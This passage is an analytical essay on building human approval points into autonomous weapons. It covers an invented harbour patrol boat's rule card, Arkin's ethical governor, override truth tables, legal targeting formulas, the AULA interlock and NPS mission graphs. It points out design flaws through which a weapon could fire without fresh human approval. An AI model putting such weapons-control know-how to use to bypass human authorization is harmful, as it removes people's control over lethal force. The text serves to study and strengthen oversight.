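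Events can depart from the plan politically as well as physically. One of CNA's questions is whether a system can seek guidance when its programming indicates an attack but the political situation is completely benign. A person would probably suspect a faulty sensor or an unannounced exercise, but a machine can detect the conflict only if someone has given it data on the political situation.

Each trigger also needs a named post to answer it. For expected civilian harm, that can follow the thresholds that armed forces already use.

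### A patrol boat and its rule card

The port, boat and rules in this example are invented. A navy guards a pier with an uncrewed boat that carries radar, a camera, a loudspeaker and a machine gun. Every morning before dawn, about sixty fishing boats leave the neighbouring harbour and pass close by. The navy fears an attack by a fast boat full of explosives. A watch officer ashore can see the uncrewed boat's video, and the port commander holds engagement authority for any shot at a vessel.

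The boat may do these things alone:

- patrol inside the port boundary and steer clear of other vessels;
- track, film and follow any vessel from at least 100 metres away;
- warn a vessel by radio, loudspeaker or searchlight;
- report any vessel that comes within 1,500 metres of the pier, and carry on.

It must get the watch officer's approval before it:

- leaves the port boundary;
- goes within 100 metres of a vessel with people aboard;
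- fires warning shots;
- breaks one of its orders in order to obey another;
- does anything that this card doesn't mention.

The system must get the port commander's approval before it fires at a vessel. Each approval covers one vessel and lapses after a minute, or immediately if the vessel stops or turns away.

It must never:

- fire at anyone in the water, or at a vessel that has stopped or surrendered;
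- fire when another vessel is within 200 metres of the target or in the line of fire;
- fire without approval, even if it has lost contact or is about to be sunk.

The first list includes a case where the boat reports but keeps going, like the "wake-up criteria" that Joint Staff J7 describe. The "never" list binds the officers too, so even the port commander can't approve a shot past a fishing boat. The navy has decided that nobody should take that shot in the few seconds available. The last prohibition would be too strict for a crewed ship, whose captain keeps the right to defend his ship and crew. The navy can accept losing this boat because nobody is aboard, but that reasoning doesn't cover the people on the pier.

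The line requiring approval for anything the card doesn't mention is probably the most important. Without it, the boat could act in situations nobody had foreseen without asking, such as by towing away a drifting dinghy with a child asleep in it. Amoroso and Tamburrini make the same point about treaties, objecting mainly that the ICRC's proposal has no strict default for unforeseen cases.

They would still find this card too lenient. The boat proposes one vessel and the port commander says yes or no, which is level 3. They would consider level 3 against crewed vessels in an empty sea, but this harbour is full of fishermen. To reach level 2, the boat would have to show the commander several possible targets and let him choose.

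### What each extra trigger costs

Each trigger on the card seems reasonable alone, but the requests add up. Suppose the navy had seven triggers and each one caught 5 percent of passing vessels. If the triggers were independent, the share of vessels that set off at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent. For the sixty fishing boats that pass every morning, the watch officer would get about 18 requests instead of the three that a single trigger would produce. The true figure would probably be lower because triggers overlap in practice (a boat that is hard to identify has often strayed from the usual route too), but a long list can still wear out the person who has to answer.

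Requests also take time, and sometimes they have to follow one another. Suppose the patrol boat classes a vessel as a threat 1,500 metres from the pier and has to fire at it before it comes within 500 metres. At 30 knots (about 15 metres a second), the vessel covers that distance in 65 seconds. If each officer takes 30 seconds to answer, one approval for warning shots and another for firing at the vessel take up 60 of them, which leaves five seconds for the warning shots and for an innocent skipper to react. There would be no time for a third approval, perhaps from a lawyer. At 10 knots, the vessel would take more than three minutes, enough for all three. The navy could save time by combining the requests into one or by sending the first one earlier, when the boat has less information about the vessel.

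Supervision requires people as well. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. If the patrol boat's camera and gun count as payloads, it needs four people, so the navy may not reduce the crew by much.

Those who want fewer triggers point to such figures. Several of CNA's questions reflect their argument: whether the mission requires action faster than a person can respond, and whether keeping the decision with a human would let the enemy decide faster. If three explosive boats attack together, a defending boat waiting for permission to fire at the first may let the other two through, and people on the pier could die.

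Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a machine which makes fewer mistakes than people on average can still make terrible ones that a person would easily avoid. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches. They also see some value in slowness, because requiring people to approve attacks ties the pace of fighting to human reaction times and makes the machines on two sides less likely to escalate a clash that nobody intended. That seems a good argument for a navy in peacetime, when an approaching boat is much more likely to carry a fisherman than an attacker. It's weaker during a raid, because the attacker hasn't agreed to the same restraint.

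A rough test for any single trigger is whether *r* × *H* is greater than *c*. Here *r* is the share of requests that a person would rightly refuse, *H* is the harm that a refusal prevents, and *c* is the average harm caused by asking, including from attacks that succeed because of the delay. Filming a fishing boat fails the test because *H* is tiny. Firing at a crewed vessel near the fleet passes easily in peacetime, even if the commander would refuse only one request in fifty. If officers refuse a type of request nearly every time, the navy should move it to the "never" list.

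Uncrewed attackers are the hardest case on this card. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defence against objects might let the patrol boat fire at an explosive drone without asking, as long as the watch officer could stop it. But the exception assumes structured surroundings, and before dawn, with sixty fishing boats about, a low drone may look much like a small boat with a man lying down in it. The navy could add structure by closing the water within 1,500 metres of the pier at night and marking a lane for the fishing fleet farther out. Fewer innocent boats would then come close enough to set off a trigger, and the case for letting the patrol boat fire at drones without asking would be stronger. The patrol boat would still need some way to tell that nobody is aboard, because a fisherman whose engine fails can drift into the closed water.

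## How are rules of engagement turned into constraints that software can check?

The navy wrote the patrol boat's card in English, for people who know what a surrendering crew looks like. So that a program can check the card, engineers first replace each phrase with facts that the program can hold as true or false, such as "another vessel is within 200 metres of the target". Then they write each rule as a formula over those facts. Most designs put the formulas in a separate checker between the software that proposes actions and the machinery that carries them out. The planning software can then be of any complexity, because the checker must pass each proposed action before it reaches the gun.

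*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) gives two reasons for using constraints where a mistake would have serious consequences. Constraints can guarantee mathematically that the system never enters a given state, and they can show which rule blocked an action. But the guarantee covers only the logic, so if someone writes the formula wrongly or a sensor supplies a false fact, the checker will apply the mistake every time.

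### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known checker of this kind is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built with U.S. Army funding. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says people generally credit Arkin's program as the first working one to reason explicitly about ethics.

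*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a system that stores each constraint as a record. The record states whether the constraint forbids or requires an action, where it comes from and whether it is active. It also contains the constraint's logical form and a plain-language description. The system keeps constraints from the law of war in long-term memory, where changing them requires two people's permission, and keeps the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory.

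One of their records shows how much the translation can change a rule. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. The logical form, "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", forbids attacking an identified target near such a place. Somebody had to choose nearness as the test and set the distance.

The software that flies the aircraft proposes a response, written ρ. The governor has to ensure that ρ never belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses. If it does, the governor replaces it with a "null response", which in the prototype means that the aircraft carries on with its mission without firing. The check runs in this order:

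1. A program turns sensor data, maps and mission settings into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks).
2. The governor checks how certain the identification is. The perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty λ, which must reach a threshold τ that people set before the mission.
3. The governor evaluates every active prohibition. If even one is true, it blocks the shot.
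4. It evaluates the obligations. If none is true, it also blocks the shot.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would keep the damage acceptable, and blocks the shot if it finds none.

Write *F* for the set of active prohibitions and *O* for the set of active obligations (C_Forbidden and C_Obligate in the original), and let *D* mean that step 5 has succeeded. Once people have authorized the mission, the aircraft may fire only if

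(λ ≥ τ) ∧ (∀*c* ∈ *F*: ¬*c*) ∧ (∃*c* ∈ *O*: *c*) ∧ *D*

In words, the identification is certain enough, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and there is an acceptable way to carry out the attack.

Requiring an obligation makes the governor stricter than most ROE. Under weapons tight, for example, a commander may decide not to fire at a hostile aircraft, but the governor permits a shot only if a rule such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" requires it. Arkin's group wants explicit obligations because listing them makes it easier to show what the operator accepted responsibility for. But whoever translates the ROE then has to change "may" to "must", which removes the discretion to leave a lawful target alone unless an operator intervenes.

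### A cemetery and a taxi

For step 5, Arkin and colleagues gave a simulated drone several weapons with invented characteristics. Against a small convoy, a Hellfire missile has a 20 percent chance of success and can harm civilians within 20 feet. A 500-pound GBU-12 bomb has a 90 percent chance and can harm them within 2,000 feet. The program starts with the most effective weapon, tries different release points, discards any that violate a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected damage.

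The program then uses a table to find how much collateral damage is acceptable for the target's military importance, which is rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage. If releasing the weapon at the best point would cause too much damage, the program tries the next most effective weapon.

In the first demonstration, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral inside the kill zone. The flight software proposes an attack, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the shot. The scenario is based on a 2006 news report that American forces had likewise declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

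In the second demonstration, a convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and the ROE oblige the drone to attack it. The governor finds a release point for the GBU-12 that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It accepts this as limited damage and permits the attack.

According to the prototype's own figures, a Hellfire would have spared the taxi if it was more than 20 feet from the impact, but would have been much less likely to stop the convoy. The program doesn't compare the two weapons, because it stops at the first one with an acceptable release point. It also has no step for consulting anyone about the taxi. The governor notifies the operator when it blocks something, but it has no verdict for cases that a person should decide. A force that wanted approval before any attack likely to hurt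 a civilian would have to add such a verdict.

These two scenes show that the program follows its rules. They give little evidence about how it would perform on a real battlefield, since the designers wrote both scenes and the simulated drone identified everything correctly. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification "a major assumption" of their research, and *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) doubts this assumption for wars in which fighters wear no uniform. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concludes that no known ethical governor could do the inference needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The governor in these scenes doesn't do that inference, because people had already entered in its table how much harm each target would justify.

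Georgia Tech researchers later rebuilt the governor to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The evidence it uses there includes raised voices. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use the architecture.

Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on component", which makes it easier to inspect and lets engineers attach it to different robots. Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that engineers have to build legal requirements into autonomous weapons from the beginning. Both can be right, because a checker can block a bad proposal but can't make the rest of the system gather the facts the checker needs. For example, adding the cemetery rule later won't help if the drone has no map of cemeteries.

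### Accepting responsibility and overriding the governor

Arkin's group built a second component, a "responsibility advisor" that an operator must go through before a mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes the steps. The advisor confirms that the operator has authority and checks the date of his training. After he picks a mission, it displays each obligation to use force, with an explanation and related cases from the news, and he must accept them one at a time. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

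They tested a partial version by having an experimenter play an inexperienced user on two missions, one of them the cemetery. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This tested only the display, since the experimenter knew what to look for. Experiments on whether it changes operators' decisions were still under way. The group calls the research a proof of concept whose constraints don't fully capture what a battlefield requires.

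During the mission, a person can override the governor, but the design makes it much harder to fire a blocked shot than to stop a permitted one. Firing a blocked shot takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, who send separate coded messages. The operator must first read and tick off each constraint that the shot would violate. The system then reports the override to higher authorities and military lawyers for review. Arkin and colleagues think it may be wise to leave out the option of firing a blocked shot, so that the system can err only by not firing. One person can stop a permitted shot immediately, without explaining why beforehand.

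Their truth table combines the governor's setting and the override with an "exclusive or", which means that an override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| May fire | No | Can fire |
| May fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

Using the same override to reverse either of the governor's decisions is dangerous because the decision can change while the override is on. Suppose the governor permits a shot and the operator overrides it to stop the attack, which puts the system in the last row. The governor recalculates constantly, and a moment later the target drives up to a hospital, so the governor's setting changes to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the system is now in the second row and can fire, although only one person has acted and this permission should require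 two. A working version could clear the override whenever the governor's setting changes, but separate signals are safer. With *G* for the governor's permission, *K* for the two-person authorization and *V* for a veto, the weapon can fire only if (*G* ∨ *K*) ∧ ¬*V*, so a veto always prevents firing.

In an override, the two officers set aside a rule, whereas an officer who answers an approval request does what the rule provides for. If a force has only overrides, its officers will have to use them for ordinary decisions and will soon stop taking the two-person procedure seriously.

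### Formulas for targets and weapons

The governor checks an attack that other software has already proposed. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a 2022 workshop paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, instead places legal tests throughout the targeting cycle, in which commanders set goals, choose targets, match weapons to them, attack and assess the results. The two main variables in these tests are MA, the military advantage a decision is expected to bring, and IH, the incidental harm it is expected to cause to civilians.

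The first test belongs to the choice of target. The law of war requires attackers who can choose between targets offering a similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. For two decisions *x* and *y*, the paper writes:

- If MA(*x*) ≈ MA(*y*) and IH(*x*) < IH(*y*), select *x*. Otherwise select *y*.

The second and third tests come when the commander chooses a weapon and a way of using it. Proportionality sets a limit *p*, and minimisation compares the options:

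- Decision *x* is legal if IH(*x*) / MA(*x*) ≤ *p*, and otherwise illegal.
- Select *y* if IH(*y*) / MA(*y*) is lower than the same ratio for every other decision.

The system repeats the tests with fresh information from the time the weapon is assigned until the attack can no longer be undone, and it must cancel the attack if the attack no longer passes them. If there are no civilians to harm, it can skip the proportionality and minimisation tests.

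The formulas need repair before anyone could use them. In the first, if the two targets offer very different advantages, the "otherwise" case selects *y*, so swapping the labels changes the answer. The legal rule doesn't have this problem because it doesn't apply to targets of different value.

The third formula can favour attacks that achieve almost nothing. For example, a commander might have three ways to attack a radar station, with these invented scores: a large bomb has MA 8 and IH 4, a small bomb has MA 6 and IH 1.5, and a burst of gunfire has MA 1 and IH 0.1. The ratios are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If *p* is 0.4, the large bomb is illegal, and minimisation selects the gunfire, which would barely damage the radar. The law lets the commander choose the small bomb if the gunfire would give up too much military advantage.

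Kwik and colleagues do have a separate filter for the commander's goals, which would reject the gunfire if he required an MA of at least 5. But in their description each filter examines the full set of options, and an option must pass all of them. The minimisation filter passes only the gunfire, which the goals filter rejects, so no option is left, even though the small bomb was lawful and effective. Applying the goals filter first, and minimisation only to the options that pass it, would solve this.

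Obtaining the numbers is harder. In the paper's scheme, people score many possible outcomes for military advantage, civilian life and other values. A machine-learning model learns from those scores to rate new outcomes, and the system weights each rating by the outcome's probability. The commander supplies minimum goals. The paper gives no value for *p*, and a value would mean little without the scores, since doubling every harm score would require doubling *p* to get the same decisions.

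Kwik and colleagues accept opaque software for the ratings because the law has no rigid standard for how a commander weighs them, but they want the legal tests to be explicit. An officer could then easily see that a ratio of 0.5 exceeded a limit of 0.4, but not why the harm was rated 4, because that rating comes from the model and the opinions of the people who scored its examples. The framework is only a proposal. Kwik and colleagues left the details and the verification to later work, and they say that separating fighters from civilians may still be very difficult.

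### Signed clauses and joint consent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would tie every AI agent to a person or organization that answers for it. For armed forces, AULA would turn the ROE, targeting directives and commander's intent into clauses that a legal officer reviews and the responsible officer signs cryptographically. A checker running alongside the agent, called the legal interlock, would test each governed act against those clauses before the agent carries it out.

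Each clause keeps its ordinary text. Drafters add code only where they can state the rule precisely, and the code covers only what the interlock must require or prevent. The rest goes to a "semantic evaluator", which judges the act against the text, or to a responsible person. This seems sensible for ROE, which mix distances and areas with phrases like "hostile intent". It suits commander's intent less well, because the interlock will enforce any parts that drafters have coded, even when serving the operation's purpose would mean departing from them.

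The interlock can reach four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate and forward. "Forward" passes the matter to a central system. "Escalate" sends it to a named person, either because the clauses can't settle it or because one of them requires this, so a drafter can use "escalate" to require human approval. Machine-learning components may make a verdict stricter, for instance by demanding a further approval, but can never turn a "deny" into an "allow". A model with convincing but mistaken output could therefore cause needless requests for approval but couldn't permit a forbidden shot.

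For designated classes of engagement, AULA requires joint consent. Each designated officer has a separately administered interlock that holds one share of a digital credential, and the weapon can fire only when enough shares are combined, so one hacked component can't authorize force. But each interlock releases its share when its own clauses produce "allow", even if the officer hasn't looked at the target. If three officers signed permissive clauses last week, their interlocks could all release their shares within a second while the officers are asleep. A force that wants a fresh human decision from each officer has to write "escalate" into each officer's clauses.

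Joint consent also makes it more likely that a justified shot won't happen. If each officer independently has a 90 percent chance of being reachable in time, a rule that requires both of two officers can be met 81 percent of the time, and a rule that requires all three of three only 73 percent. A rule that requires any two of three can be met about 97 percent of the time and still needs more than one person's consent.

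The interlock records the version of the clause, the verdict and the time, so that investigators can tell which version of the rules of engagement was in force when the weapon fired.

AULA is a design with no field results. Blycha and colleagues leave its use in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and say they intend to compare configurations in simulation. Their worked defence example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

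The closest they cite to a test is a study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a fixed layer of rules around four leading AI models that gave advice for government departments. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored answers, and it declined high-risk questions or sent them to a human. That supports keeping the rules outside the model. However, they limit their recommendations to single questions and answers and exclude systems that act autonomously, so the study is weak evidence that the approach would work in a weapon.

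### Permit, forbid or ask

The patrol boat's card needs a third verdict too. Take its rule that the boat must have the port commander's approval before it fires at a vessel, along with two of the prohibitions that limit such a shot. The program needs three facts:

- *S*: the target has stopped or surrendered.
- *N*: another vessel is within 200 metres of the target or in the line of fire.
- *A*: the port commander approved a shot at this vessel less than a minute ago, and it hasn't stopped or turned away since.

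If the program knows all three, the rule is short:

- Forbid if *S* ∨ *N*.
- Permit if ¬*S* ∧ ¬*N* ∧ *A*.
- Ask if ¬*S* ∧ ¬*N* ∧ ¬*A*.

Even this requires decisions that the card leaves open. "Stopped" might mean moving at less than two knots, but a boat with a dead engine in a three-knot tide moves faster than that over the ground. The program therefore has to measure speed through the water, or allow for the tide.

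Suppose fog hides the area behind the target. The sensors haven't detected another vessel, so the program has no statement that one is there. Many logic programs treat anything they can't prove as false. Such a program would set *N* to false, and if the commander had approved the shot, the boat would fire into the fog. To prevent this, the program has to treat the presence of another vessel as unknown rather than false when the sensors can't see the area.

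A standard remedy is the three-valued logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene, which adds "unknown" between false and true. "Or" takes the higher of two values, so "unknown or true" is true and "unknown or false" is unknown. The boat asks if *S* ∨ *N* comes out as unknown, which gives these results:

| Stopped or surrendered (*S*) | Another vessel too near (*N*) | Approved (*A*) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
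| No | No | Yes | Permit |
| No | No | No | Ask for approval |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Forbid |
| No | Unknown | Yes | Ask whether the water is clear |
| No | Unknown | No | Ask both |
| Yes | Unknown | Yes or no | Forbid |

In the fourth row the commander has already approved the shot but can't waive the ban on firing past another vessel. So the boat has to ask for the missing fact, and may fire only if somebody can establish that the water is clear. In the last row the missing fact makes no difference because the target has stopped, so the program forbids the shot without asking anyone. Measurement errors can also produce unknowns. If the radar may be wrong by 20 metres, a vessel that appears 190 metres from the target could be on either side of the limit.

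Approval doesn't need an "unknown" value because the boat either holds an approval less than a minute old or it doesn't. The time limit also means that if the commander changes his mind and the message fails to get through, the boat can act on the old approval for at most a minute.

Following the card's instruction to ask before doing anything it doesn't mention, the verdict on a proposed action defaults to "ask" when no rule gives one. The ethical governor blocks the shot by default. That is safe for a gun, but the same default would leave the boat unable to report a drifting dinghy and get permission to tow it.

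Rules can also conflict. The simplest policy ranks "forbid" above "ask" and "ask" above "permit", and applies the strictest verdict. If the commander approves a shot and a fishing boat then comes within 200 metres of the target, the approval gives "permit" but the prohibition gives "forbid", so the armed boat does not fire. Software that controls access to computer files often uses a similar policy, in which a denial overrides a permission.

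Taking the strictest verdict works for a gun because it is always possible not to fire, but a boat under way must always do something. Suppose the port commander orders the boat to stay between the pier and any unidentified vessel, and the harbourmaster orders it to keep out of the main channel while a ferry is moving. An unidentified vessel then comes up the channel ahead of the ferry. Entering the channel would break the second order, and staying out would break the first. The strictest verdict would keep the boat out of the channel without asking for approval, although the card requires approval before the boat breaks one order to obey another.

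The checker therefore also has to test whether any manoeuvre available to the boat satisfies every order in force. If none does, it returns the verdict "ask" and names the conflicting orders in the request. The boat will still be breaking one of them while it waits for an answer, so the navy has to choose a fallback for that time. The navy could avoid the request by ranking the two orders in advance, with the ferry first. That would be right if the unidentified vessel is a fishing boat with engine trouble, but it would leave the way to the pier open if the vessel is full of explosives.

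## How are approval points built into a mission plan and checked before launch?

Checkers like the ethical governor evaluate one action at a time while the machine is running. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), the U.S. Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, instead write the whole mission in advance as a graph. Each node is a goal, such as "search area A", and the arrows leading out of it show what the vehicle does next. An officer can read the graph, try the routes through it and approve it before launch.

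An approval point in such a graph is a goal of asking a person a question, such as whether to counterattack. It works only if every route to the attack passes through it, and engineers can check that in advance.

### A submarine crew in software

The graphs run on a software design called the Rational Behavior Model, which dates from 1993. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, compare its three levels of control to the crew of a submarine:

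- The execution level does the work of the sailors at the controls. It moves the rudder and sets the engine speed in real time.
- The tactical level does the work of the officers on watch. It combines those movements into tasks, such as following a course or searching an area, and keeps a record of the vehicle's surroundings.
- The strategic level does the work of the commanding officer. It chooses the next goal.

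The strategic level has no information about position, speed or time. It orders a goal, waits for one of a few permitted answers, and looks up which goal comes next. The same answers always produce the same sequence of goals. The NPS group calls this arrangement a mission execution automaton. It consists of a graph of goals and something outside the graph that carries them out and reports back. That can be a robot, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, so an officer can rehearse a mission without a vehicle.

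The drawback of this simplicity is that the strategic level depends completely on the tactical level's reports. If the tactical level doesn't detect that the vehicle has entered a prohibited area, the mission continues as planned.

### Why a broken rule needs its own exit

The early graphs had two exits from each goal, success and failure. In the group's standard example, an underwater vehicle searches area A. If the search fails, it goes on to area B. If the search succeeds, it tries to take a sample there. It then goes on to area B if it gets the sample and returns to base if it doesn't. After searching area B, it meets a second vehicle and returns to base, whatever the results. There are only 18 possible sequences of successes and failures, so one person could try them all in an afternoon.

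The group then added ethical constraints, written as yes-or-no questions that the vehicle must be able to answer, such as whether it is outside a hazardous area. At first they treated a violated constraint as a failed goal, so the designer had to send the vehicle to the same next goal in either case. This was a problem because a vehicle that has searched area A and found nothing should usually try area B, while one that can't search area A without breaking a rule may need to consult somebody.

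Brutzman and colleagues suggested a third exit in 2013 and later adopted it. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) explain that the vehicle takes the constraint exit when it recognizes that its current goal conflicts with a rule. It takes the failure exit only when it can't recover. If an engine doesn't start on the first try, the vehicle takes no exit and keeps trying.

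Suppose an uncrewed submarine is following an enemy submarine that illegally enters a protected marine reserve. In the 2013 design, the uncrewed submarine either abandons the mission or asks its commanders to decide, much as a human captain might. A mission plan can use the same exit to request approval before lethal force.

The third exit has since acquired other uses. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) also uses it when a goal runs out of time or when the vehicle can't tell whether it has succeeded. In later missions it is called the "exception" exit and is used for unexpected problems generally. Using one exit for all these cases keeps the graphs small, but an officer who receives a message from it may have to grant permission, allow more time or deal with a broken sensor, so the message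 has to include the reason it was sent.

### A sailor overboard, branch by branch

Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, apply the method to four naval missions: finding a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, protecting a merchant ship from pirates, and defending a harbour against a deception involving a hospital ship. The first is the simplest. A drone helps the ship's crew find the sailor and then watches him until he is safe. Brutzman (2019), in *SailorOverboard.xml*, the file that defines the mission, gives five working goals and their exits:

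| Goal | On success | On failure | On exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | Goal 2 | Goal 7 | Goal 8 |
| 2. Go to the sailor's best known position | Goal 4 | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search for the sailor | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Track the sailor until safe | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return for recovery | Goal 6 | Goal 7 | Goal 8 |

The other three goals end the mission. In goal 6 the drone halts and prepares for pickup, in goal 7 it halts and deploys a beacon so the ship can find it, and in goal 8 it halts and awaits orders.

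If the launch goes well, the drone flies straight to the sailor's best known position. If it finds him there, it starts tracking him. If it doesn't, it searches, then tracks him if the search succeeds or returns to the ship if it fails. An exception during any of these three goals also sends it back. The return can succeed, fail or meet an unexpected problem, which gives the three endings.

The mission can unfold in 29 ways that need testing, counted backwards from the return. The return can end in three ways. Tracking has three exits that all lead to the return, so the mission can continue from tracking in 3 × 3 = 9 ways. From the search there are 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 ways, and from goal 2 there are 9 + 15 + 3 = 27. The two ways the launch can go wrong bring the total to 29.

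Answering "failure" at goal 4 shows that a drone that loses sight of the sailor flies home instead of searching again. That may be acceptable, because the ship's crew and perhaps other drones are also looking for him, but the captain should know this before launch.

This mission has no approval point either. The drone waits for orders only if an exception occurs at launch or on the way back. It stays close to the ship, where a supervisor can order it to stand off or can take manual control of it.

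### Asking before a counterattack

The hospital-ship mission has an approval point. In this scenario, attackers secretly board a hospital ship in harbour and plant transmitters that give off threatening signals, hoping that the navy's own robots will attack it. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) presents two versions of the defence. In the first, a swarm of robots detects signals above a set threshold, moves towards them and attacks, damaging or sinking the hospital ship.

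The second version adds two goals between the approach and the attack. The swarm must identify the contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and then a person must answer "Confirm In-Port Counterattack?" If the person authorizes lethal force, the swarm attacks the terrorists. If not, the hospital ship is safe, all the defence forces receive an alert, and the swarm searches for intruders. A refusal therefore gives the swarm another task as well as stopping the attack.

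The two diagrams illustrate the case for asking a person but don't test it. Brutzman and McGhee chose an example in which the signals are false and the person answers correctly. If a real attack were under way, the defenders would lose time while the person decided. The diagram labels the question a "rapid-response human checkpoint" but doesn't give a time for it.

The pirate mission requires more human decisions. People decide whether to start warning the pirates, whether to escalate, and what to do when ammunition runs low. They must also confirm the vehicle's identification of the boats before it may use lethal force. The vehicle then attacks the boats in order of priority and repeats the attack while its authorization lasts, so one approval can cover several attacks. Humans watching can interrupt the vehicle. In 2020 Brutzman and colleagues also let people give authorization at the time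 or in advance, with the vehicle storing it in memory. As with AULA's signed clauses, the vehicle may act on an advance authorization without anyone having looked at the target since it was given.

If the designer hasn't drawn a failure exit from a goal in the diagram, the vehicle follows the success exit instead. This is convenient for a goal like photographing nearby boats, because a blurred photograph shouldn't end the mission. But if the program records an officer's "no" as a failure and the designer has forgotten to draw that exit, the refusal would lead to the attack. A safer rule would be to reject any mission in which an approval goal lacks one of its three exits. Engineers can also check whether the vehicle could attack without approval by deleting the "yes" arrow from the graph and looking for any route that still reaches the attack.

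### From a diagram to a proof

The group writes each diagram in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a fixed vocabulary in XML (a text format for labelled data), so that a computer can check it. AVCL has a dozen types of goal, including search, patrol, rendezvous and attack. Each entry names a goal's type, area, duration and exits. Standard software checks that every entry has the right form, and other programs translate the file into various programming languages or run it in a simulator.

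This first check finds missing or malformed entries but not plausible values that are wrong. The sailor mission seems to contain such an error. A comment in the file places the launch area at Monterey, at nearly 122 degrees west, but the program reads a longitude of 121.506 with no minus sign. West is negative by the usual convention, so that point is in the Yellow Sea off China. The error is harmless in a demonstration file, but it would be very serious in the boundary of a zone where a weapon may fire.

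The second check uses the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal description of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and how they relate to each other. A program converts the AVCL file into three-part statements, such as "Goal 2, on failure, Goal 3". The statements are written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), so reasoning software can look for contradictions in them, and the planner can query them to see whether the mission meets its prerequisites and the ROE.

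Two properties connect a mission to the vehicle that will carry it out. "Can execute" (canExecute) means that the vehicle can complete a given goal. "Can identify" (canIdentify) means that it can recognize when it is about to violate a given constraint. For a vehicle *v*, the requirement is roughly this:

- For every goal *g* assigned to *v*, canExecute(*v*, *g*).
- For every constraint *c* on those goals, canIdentify(*v*, *c*).

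The patrol boat has a rule against firing at a vessel that has stopped. If nobody has declared that the boat can recognize a stopped vessel, the mission should fail the check before the boat leaves its mooring. A checker that tested only individual actions might not reveal the problem until the boat had a target.

According to Brutzman and colleagues, the ontology can prove that a vehicle complies with its constraints in every possible execution of the mission, and that at least some executions might achieve the goals. The second proof matters because a boat that stayed moored would comply with every constraint without achieving the goals.

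These proofs depend on what people have declared. The reasoning software relies on the entry "can identify" because it cannot test the boat's camera. The model also leaves out the conditions for starting a goal, what counts as success or failure, and the signs that a violation is near. Brutzman and colleagues expect developers and commanders to describe these separately, in text and diagrams. They also assume that the planners have already settled any conflicts between rules.

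### Loops, undecidable logic and invisible officers

Loops make testing harder. Suppose the designer of the sailor mission adds an arrow from tracking back to searching, so that the drone searches again if it loses sight of the sailor. Allowing up to three returns raises the number of possible sequences from 29 to 101. With no limit on returns, the number of sequences is infinite, and a drone that keeps losing the sailor may never come home. The group first restricted loops because they made proofs difficult, but now allows them if a time limit ensures that the mission will finish. Other conditions can also end a loop, such as low power or an order from a person. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues left writing all such conditions into AVCL for later work.

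The group first tried to do its proofs in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, but stopped because the questions could be undecidable, meaning that no procedure is guaranteed to finish with a yes or a no. A planner might therefore wait forever to learn whether a mission was safe. The group still uses Prolog to step through missions by hand.

OWL avoids that problem but has two drawbacks. The first is that it assumes facts may exist which nobody has written down. Suppose a rule requires every attack goal to have an approving officer, and a planner forgets to name one. An OWL reasoner infers that an unnamed approving officer exists, so the mission passes without an error. This is a serious mistake in a system meant to guarantee human approval. The patrol boat was right to treat a vessel hidden by fog as unknown, but a blank space on an order usually means that somebody forgot to fill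 it in.

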